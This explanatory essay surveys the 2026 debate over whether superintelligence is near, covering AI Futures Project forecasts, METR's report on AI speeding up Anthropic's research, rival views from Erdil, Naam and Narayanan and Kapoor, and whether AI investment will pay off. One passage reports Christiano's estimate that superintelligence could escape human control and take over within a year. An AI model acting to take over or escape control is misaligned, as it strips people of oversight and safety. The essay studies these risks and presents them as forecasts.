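# The dispute over near-term superintelligence and an AI stall or financial bust

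## What is being disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to. Among people who study the field, some expect it within a few years, some expect it to take decades, and some think current methods will level off well short of it. The companies and their suppliers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. People also disagree about whether that spending will pay off, which is a separate question because someone who is right about the technology can still be wrong about the finances.

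Both arguments intensified in November 2026. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved their forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers to 2027. Mother Jones reported that month, however, that even among the nonprofits most worried about AI, most people put the extreme risks a few years away. Two weeks after the update, the shares of many large AI companies fell to their lowest prices in a year, as CNA reported in *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The fall does not refute the forecasters, since share prices depend on much besides what the next model can do.

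### Which milestone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term than superintelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that a date for AGI means little without the forecaster's wording. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), counts AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

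The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and instead forecasts when narrower milestones will be reached. Under its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR could still be mediocre at law or medicine. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at these tasks, which the Project roughly defines as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

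Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. If each round is faster than the last, so that many years of progress happen in a short time, the result is called an intelligence explosion. SAR gets so much attention because it might lead to one, though its definition does not guarantee this. In the Project's 2025 simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence took only months in some runs, while in others progress stalled until more computing power became available.

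Two forecasts from November 2026 show how easily different milestones can be confused. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gives one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano's milestone is much harder to reach, so his lower probability does not show that he is more cautious, and a person could hold both views at once. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is small but real, because both forecasts concern the same milestone in the same year.

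Forecasters can still disagree widely about timing when they use the same milestone. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

There is also a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Alexander gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2034, and even odds that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of that point. His dates for capability and for employment could therefore be a decade apart.

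### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a named milestone. Headlines tend to carry a single year taken from it, and a lot depends on which one. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief like this:

| Period | Chance the milestone arrives in it | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 11% | 40% |
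| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2046–2055 | 5% | 90% |
| After 2055, or never | 10% | – |

Three dates describe her forecast. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, though she gives that year only a 15% chance. The median, the date by which the milestone has an even chance of arriving, is the end of 2030. The 90th percentile is the end of 2055.

Real timeline forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

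Press coverage of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) ran into this problem. The scenario depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, the forecasters' most likely year at the time of publication. Their medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released a new model that December, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old most likely year with new figures based on medians, and so reported a longer delay than the forecasters had announced. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains the errors.

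A forecaster whose median date is late can still consider an early date plausible. Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. People who repeat a forecast may also leave out its conditions. For example, the November figures from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

### How models improve, and how people measure it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the computing power that goes into the models a company releases. After learning to predict text, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's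 *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that in every domain with checkable answers and thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best of them within a few years.

Researchers often combine gains from more hardware and better algorithms into one measure called "effective compute". If a new method reaches last year's scores with half the computing power, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the amount of hardware doubled.

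Finding better algorithms means testing ideas, which takes experimental compute. Much of the argument over self-improvement depends on this need for compute. An AI that writes code instantly does not make experiments run faster, so a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for chips. The AI Futures Project therefore treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of picking the right experiments and learning from them. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with each experiment.

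The same bottleneck matters when interpreting claims about uplift, which is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. An uplift of 2 among a company's staff does not double its rate of progress if its supply of chips stays fixed. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by some factor is a much bigger deal than making employees more productive by the same factor.

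AI progress is hard to measure over several years because models soon master each new benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with scores on the old one (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). One remedy is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, which the evaluation group METR used in its November report on the company (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

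METR's own remedy is the time horizon. Its researchers took tasks ranging from a second's work to research problems that take an expert a full day, and rated each by how long it takes a skilled person. They then found the length of task that a given model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR tested in December 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures refer to how long the work takes a person, not how long the model can run.

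People can agree on all these measurements and still disagree about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses Lifland and Erdil as an example. A forecaster with long timelines may expect the same rise in benchmark scores as everyone else but think the scores are a poor guide to how close AI is to human-level work.

### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies. The Business Times, in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), put the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at roughly $700 billion. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer firms that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

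Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years they expect it to be useful, and the yearly charge against profits is called depreciation. A company makes an operating loss when its revenue is less than its running costs plus depreciation. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips, rents them out for $4 billion a year and pays $1 billion a year for electricity and staff. If the chips last five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and the firm makes an operating profit of $1 billion a year. If they last two years, depreciation is $5 billion a year and the firm loses $2 billion a year. Interest on its loans would reduce the profit or add to the loss. The dollar amounts are invented, but the range of lifespans comes from The Business Times, which estimates that an AI chip may be profitable for only two to five years.

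### Three claims that people run together

"Superintelligence is near" is a claim about what AI will be able to do within a few years. "Progress will stall" means new models will stop being much better than old ones, whatever companies spend on them. "Investors will lose money" means the people who paid for the build-out will not get their money back.

The first two claims cannot both be true of the same years, but both can be false, because AI might keep improving for decades without reaching superintelligence. The first claim also does not require an intelligence explosion. Smith thinks AI would become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years just by continuing to improve at its present steady rate.

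The claim about investors depends least on the others. The Business Times argues for it while accepting that AI will almost certainly transform economies over the coming decades. In its precedents, investors lost money on technologies that later proved useful. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and wiped out thousands of investors, but the railways went on to transform the country. By 2001 only a few percent of the optical fibre laid in America was in use, and WorldCom and Global Crossing failed before internet traffic filled the network. Investors can also lose money for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. The Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* mentions rising interest rates and low-cost Chinese competitors, either of which could bankrupt a heavily indebted company even as models kept improving.

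Crossing the possible paths for the technology with the possible results for investors gives six combinations. The stories are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Path of the technology | Investors profit | Investors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a few years | One company automates its own research, sells systems that do most office work, and earns enough to repay its lenders early. | Models improve very fast, but rivals match each release within months. Some give theirs away as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Prices fall close to the cost of electricity, and the firms that borrowed to buy chips go bankrupt. |
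| Steady improvement, no superintelligence for decades | Businesses take up each generation of models as it comes, and the data centres stay full. | Demand arrives, but five years after the loans fall due. The chips are obsolete by then, and whoever buys the buildings cheaply makes the profit. |
| Progress stalls | Companies stop paying for ever larger training runs. Customers keep finding uses for the models they have, and chips bought for research earn rent instead. | A new model costs ten times as much as the last and is hardly better. Customers switch to free models, and lenders refuse to refinance the data centres. |

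The bottom-left story, slow progress with healthy profits, may be the least intuitive. It requires existing models to have a great deal of unused value. Semafor made this case in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, arguing that with more data centres, current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately.

Most people in the dispute hold one or more of four positions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because AI already speeds up AI research and the speed-up may compound. A second group expects AI to keep improving but thinks superintelligence is much further off. It includes the proponents of "AI as Normal Technology", who expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI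 as Normal Technology*. A third group expects current methods to stop improving because they lack something essential, such as the ability to go on learning from experience. Critics of the boom's finances expect the industry to lose its investors' money, and anyone in the other three groups could agree with them.

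## The case that superintelligence could arrive within a few years

Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years think AI will speed up its own development, though it might get there just by improving at its present rate. They argue that AI research is a cognitive task like any other, so a company that makes its AI better at research can use that AI to build the next one. The argument has four steps.

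1. AI does a growing share of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. AI progress therefore speeds up.
3. Faster progress gives the company better AI researchers sooner, and they speed up progress again. Eventually the company has a SAR and no longer needs human researchers.
4. The company then has something like a huge, very fast research staff, which it can direct at whatever AI still does worse than people. The remaining human advantages soon disappear.

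People can accept that AI is speeding up research and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Good ideas might get harder to find as quickly as AIs get better at research, which would keep the speed-up from growing. An AI that is brilliant at machine learning might also take years to become a good lawyer or manager, because computers can check less of the work in those jobs.

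Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much progress the companies had made. Then METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

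Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report, which they call their biggest single source of evidence. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues use this guess to estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest that progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is roughly the 0.7 they attribute to AI.

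In August, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If SAR does arrive in 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within months to arrive before 2028.

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo also gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose timelines are much longer, puts that chance at around 20%.

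The size of the change is a reason for some caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029, respectively, for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than SAR. METR's report was much better evidence than they had in August, but a forecast that moves by years in under three months, largely because of one report about one company, could move back.

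The assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much may also be false. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want a pause themselves. If they get one, SAR could arrive much later, and the delay wouldn't show that their forecast was wrong.

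### Six ways to get from a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

| Method | What the forecasters extend into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
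| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027, or later with data from May |

In the first method, the forecasters estimate how AI's research taste now compares with that of human researchers, and how fast it is improving. They then extend that trend until AI's taste is good enough for SAR. They leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the date should be too late if the speed-up compounds. The estimate of AI's current taste is the weakest input, because an AI can write a plausible research plan today, but it might take months of experiments to find out whether the plan was any good.

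In August, Lifland and colleagues used a simple form of the labour uplift method to forecast the Automated Coder. They assumed that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

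Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was already half the average of 4 in an Anthropic survey from April. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the exaggeration stays constant, it has a limited effect on the forecast, because it does not change how fast the gain doubles. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other two numbers are unchanged, the forecast date becomes May 2029, a year later than before. If the uplift was 2 but the gain doubles every ten months, the date becomes early 2030.

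The date therefore depends most on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling at the same rate. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the gain doubled about every two months. But part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, so Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who both thought the doubling was slower.

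For the automation method, the forecasters used an Anthropic graph of how the percentage of research tasks at each level of automation has changed. Benjamin Todd, who extended the same data, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The weak assumption is that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If choosing experiments takes a tenth of a researcher's week and AI does everything else instantly, she can work at most ten times as fast until AI can choose experiments too.

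The next method compares uplift with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lifland and colleagues infer that each new point on the index has recently multiplied uplift by more than earlier points did, and they extend that increase in a straight line. This gives a date of December 2027 if the employees' reports are accurate. If AI was hardly helping Anthropic's research a year ago, the whole speed-up must have happened within twelve months, and the date moves earlier, to July. Both dates depend on how quickly the multiplier is changing, which is hard to estimate from such a short history, and a few bad data points could shift them a lot.

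Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, has a toy model that predicts superintelligence in about a year. SAR would have to come first, so it would arrive some time in 2027. Davidson's result depends on a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms keep progress accelerating without more chips. Whether that can happen is a main point of dispute, so his model gives little additional evidence to anyone who doubts it.

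The more elaborate AI Futures Model simulates AI development many times under different assumptions and includes the effect of automation on the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027, and in the median case AI had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. The dates became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

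Filtering like this makes sense if the model is sound and the real world is one of its faster cases. But the model had treated those cases as very unlikely, which suggests that it may be wrong about how automation affects progress. If so, the remaining simulations may have matched November's figure for the wrong reasons, and their dates for SAR would mean little. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, put fully automated coding three to five years later than before, in significant part because it projected smaller speed-ups before that point. METR's estimate suggests that this projection was too low, so the model's error may lie there. In November Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

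Five of the six methods put SAR in 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Most of the data come from Anthropic, and more than one calculation uses its employees' self-reports. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasters used the filtered simulations to decide which settings were plausible for it. However, the extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels all leave out the effect of further automation, so their dates are probably too late if the speed-up from automation compounds.

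### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts with the doubled rate of progress and works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce it. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the Anthropic report or see the unredacted version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole acceleration in effective compute has to come from better algorithms, so they must improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That range follows if algorithms previously supplied between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. She widens it to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

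Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding those algorithms, so with the same chips, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She also expects faster researchers to use up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be around 10 after several months, which she compares to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside.

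Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported an average uplift of about 12, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well. It gives her estimate some support, but the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and she warns that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. If the employees were exaggerating as much as Kokotajlo assumed in August, the real figure would be nearer 6.

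She argues that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She thinks it reasonable to expect, by default, that better AI will speed up researchers more and more. But the one-year figure comes from extending the trend and is not her median date for superintelligence.

### Christiano, Patel and the example of mathematics

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He describes this AI as much better than humans at almost everything and says humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He puts the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

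These numbers are judgements. Christiano says in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there is no quantitative model for the probability of a takeover and there are no similar past events to compare it with. He thinks the risk is high over the next three years, and that much of it comes after the first year.

One of Christiano's main reasons is the surge of mathematical results that AI produced in October 2026, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade's advances (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He asks what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He admits that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that its researchers are more likely to run short of computing power, but AI companies are putting a great deal of money and attention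 into automating it.

The comparison shows that AI can go from helping experts to outpacing them in a short time. It is weaker evidence of how fast AI research would go. A computer can check a formal proof without waiting for experimental results, but a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Running the large experiment takes chips and time, however capable the AI that proposed the method.

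Christiano's case depends only partly on a sudden acceleration in AI research. On his view, superintelligence could arrive around 2030 even without one. He said there is no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, by the end of that period there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

Dwarkesh Patel has more recently arrived at a similar date. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Patel calls this superintelligence, but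 it is closer to TED-AI, since AI could match the best experts without being much better than them.

Patel changed his mind after watching AI improve in fields where computers can check the answers and thinking about what that meant for AI research. One commenter, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he was not seeing anything like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly. He thinks it is a mistake to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore requires AI to become excellent at AI research while it is still unreliable in many ordinary jobs, and then to overcome those weaknesses quickly.

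### Ties to the AI companies

None of these forecasters is on the staff of an AI company. Christiano, who has the closest ties to one, once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI. His main job is running the Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, and he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He gave the lectures and the interview in a personal capacity.

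The forecasters still depend heavily on information from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data but decided what METR could publish. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and, according to Cotra, wrote in its filing for the sale that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Investors might pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. The data may still be accurate, and METR drew its own conclusions from them, but other researchers cannot check the redacted evidence.

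### Mowshowitz's partial dissent

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts most of the argument and agrees that the forecasts have moved in the right direction. But he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He points out that past observations are noisy and that, when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date by a lot.

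Mowshowitz was also much less surprised by METR's findings than the forecasters were. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work, and he thinks outsiders should have believed them months earlier. In his view, part of November's shift was people catching up with evidence they had neglected, so its size is a poor measure of how much the world changed that month. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

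## The case that AI will keep improving but superintelligence is further off

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is possible but unlikely, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He puts the probability of an early explosion at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. On a podcast with Patel in November 2026, the two agreed that these probabilities are not hugely different and that either is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

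### Erdil on compute, data and experience

Most of their disagreement is about the software-only singularity that Davidson's toy model relies on. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Its AIs find ways to use both more efficiently, the improved AIs find further ways, and the loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this, and he gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

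If the loop fizzles out early, AI can still get much better, but companies will have to keep adding chips, collecting data and finding out what works in practice. Erdil took a similar view in 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the pair emphasised hardware and "complementary innovations", the other inventions that a new technology needs before it is much use. An AI that could run a warehouse, for example, needs someone to build cheap, reliable robots for it to control. Despite their long timelines, Erdil and Besiroglu still had high expectations of AI, and were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two.

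Erdil has moved his forecasts much earlier. His 2023 median for AI doing almost all fully remote jobs works out at about 2063. In 2025 he told Patel that he expected an AI remote worker able to do literally everything around 2045. The milestones differ a little, but his forecast has clearly moved closer to those of the people he disagrees with.

A shortage of data may be the hardest of these obstacles to remove. In some subjects, AI companies can generate their own data, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. In mathematics, for example, an AI writes many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the company trains its next model on the ones that pass. Models can also practise in simulations, which is how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours.

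A computer can check code too, so AI might automate much of AI research and then struggle with other jobs. Nobody has a realistic simulation of running a hospital for ten years, and good managers have never written down much of what they know. A model that learns more from each example would need fewer examples of this kind of work, but it would still need some.

Kokotajlo expects this problem to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research, because the automated researchers will build AIs that learn fast from many kinds of experience. Patel has some evidence for his view. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did in pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text. But the data had improved mostly because researchers filtered it better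 or generated synthetic text. Both tasks require expertise only in machine learning, so an AI that was good only at machine learning could presumably do them too.

This helps Patel's case for text, but it is weaker evidence about skills that people learn on the job. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel replied that some measures of general learning already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. An AI that did well on that test would be a better learner, but it would still need a source of experience of the hospital.

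### Naam on diminishing returns

Even an AI that needs no human help with research might not set off an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction writer, divides AI self-improvement into five types. In the weakest, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI works with increasing autonomy, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Returns accelerate only in the fifth, which leads to superintelligence. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

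He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose a company makes its AI 10% better. In a self-sustaining loop, the improved AI adds another 10%, then another, and so on. If the loop is only a fifth as strong, the AI adds another 2%, then 0.4%, and the total never exceeds 12.5%. The AI's own contribution soon fades, though the company can still make progress by buying chips and hiring people.

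Naam thinks the loop is weak partly because keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more than the last, and inferred that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

A company could try to overcome this by running a great many automated researchers. Patel estimates that each would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. Naam replies in a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that adding agents is much better for getting through many problems quickly than for solving harder ones. In the experiments he examined, the gains on hard problems often shrank very fast as the number of agents rose, and the gains may stop altogether.

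OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is a counterexample, since many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman in formal mathematics, where a machine can check every answer, but he thinks this does not imply superhuman judgement elsewhere. If machine learning research turns out to be more like mathematics than he expects, swarms could help it more than his figures imply.

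Naam's case also looked stronger in September than it does now. He argued then that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but in November METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic. That finding doesn't refute the argument about diminishing returns, because it concerns one company and the rate of progress could double once and then hold steady. But estimates of the loop's strength based on earlier data are probably too low. Naam said that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that people should update his conclusion as the data change.

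### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, focus more on how long AI takes to have practical effects than on how fast it improves. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful applications with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A hospital, for example, may take years to trust a method that a laboratory might invent in months, train its staff and change its procedures.

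Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. *AI anxiety*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, makes the same comparison and notes that, in early 2026, fewer than one in five US business establishments had adopted AI. Firms that adopt it have to reorganise their data, redesign their procedures and retrain their workers. This work can reduce measured output before the benefits appear.

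Noah Smith reads the history differently. He argues in Noahpinion that a technology usually reaches a point where adopting it makes economic sense, and that productivity then rises very quickly wherever people adopt it. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification. On this view, an industry could ignore AI for years and then change quite suddenly, so low adoption today is a poor guide to how long the change will take.

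Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are limits to how far AI can outperform people. An AI can be far better than any human at chess because the rules determine everything that matters. Much of what happens in politics depends on chance, which no amount of intelligence can predict. They therefore predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people working in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

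They believed that relatively few tasks were like chess, where human limitations leave AI a lot of room to do better. Mathematics has since turned out to be such a task. Their predictions about politics and persuasion could still be right, because mathematics, unlike those fields, involves no luck. But the mathematical results make it harder to assume, without testing, that human experts are close to the best possible performance. AI research could also have plenty of room for improvement.

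Kokotajlo debated Narayanan in June 2025. According to Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly, while Kokotajlo argued that an intelligence explosion is approaching fast. In Kokotajlo's scenario, slow adoption outside AI companies doesn't matter much at first, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The company could build several more generations before most firms had adopted the first. Slow adoption would delay superintelligence only if the company needed something from those hospitals and banks, such as the data and practical experience discussed above.

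The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, and they all agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen.

### Why output might grow slowly anyway

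Some economists accept that AI capabilities are improving very rapidly but still expect moderate economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are extremely bullish on AI but think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, about twice the current rate. They were responding to people such as Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written that it could reach 30% or more.

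This is a claim about output, so it could be true even if superintelligence arrives next year. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu took almost the opposite position, rejecting an intelligence explosion but expecting explosive economic growth.

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. If they will be twice as rich, growth averages 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Double-digit growth is therefore a much bigger claim than it sounds. They think it requires all of the following:

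1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody can buy it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

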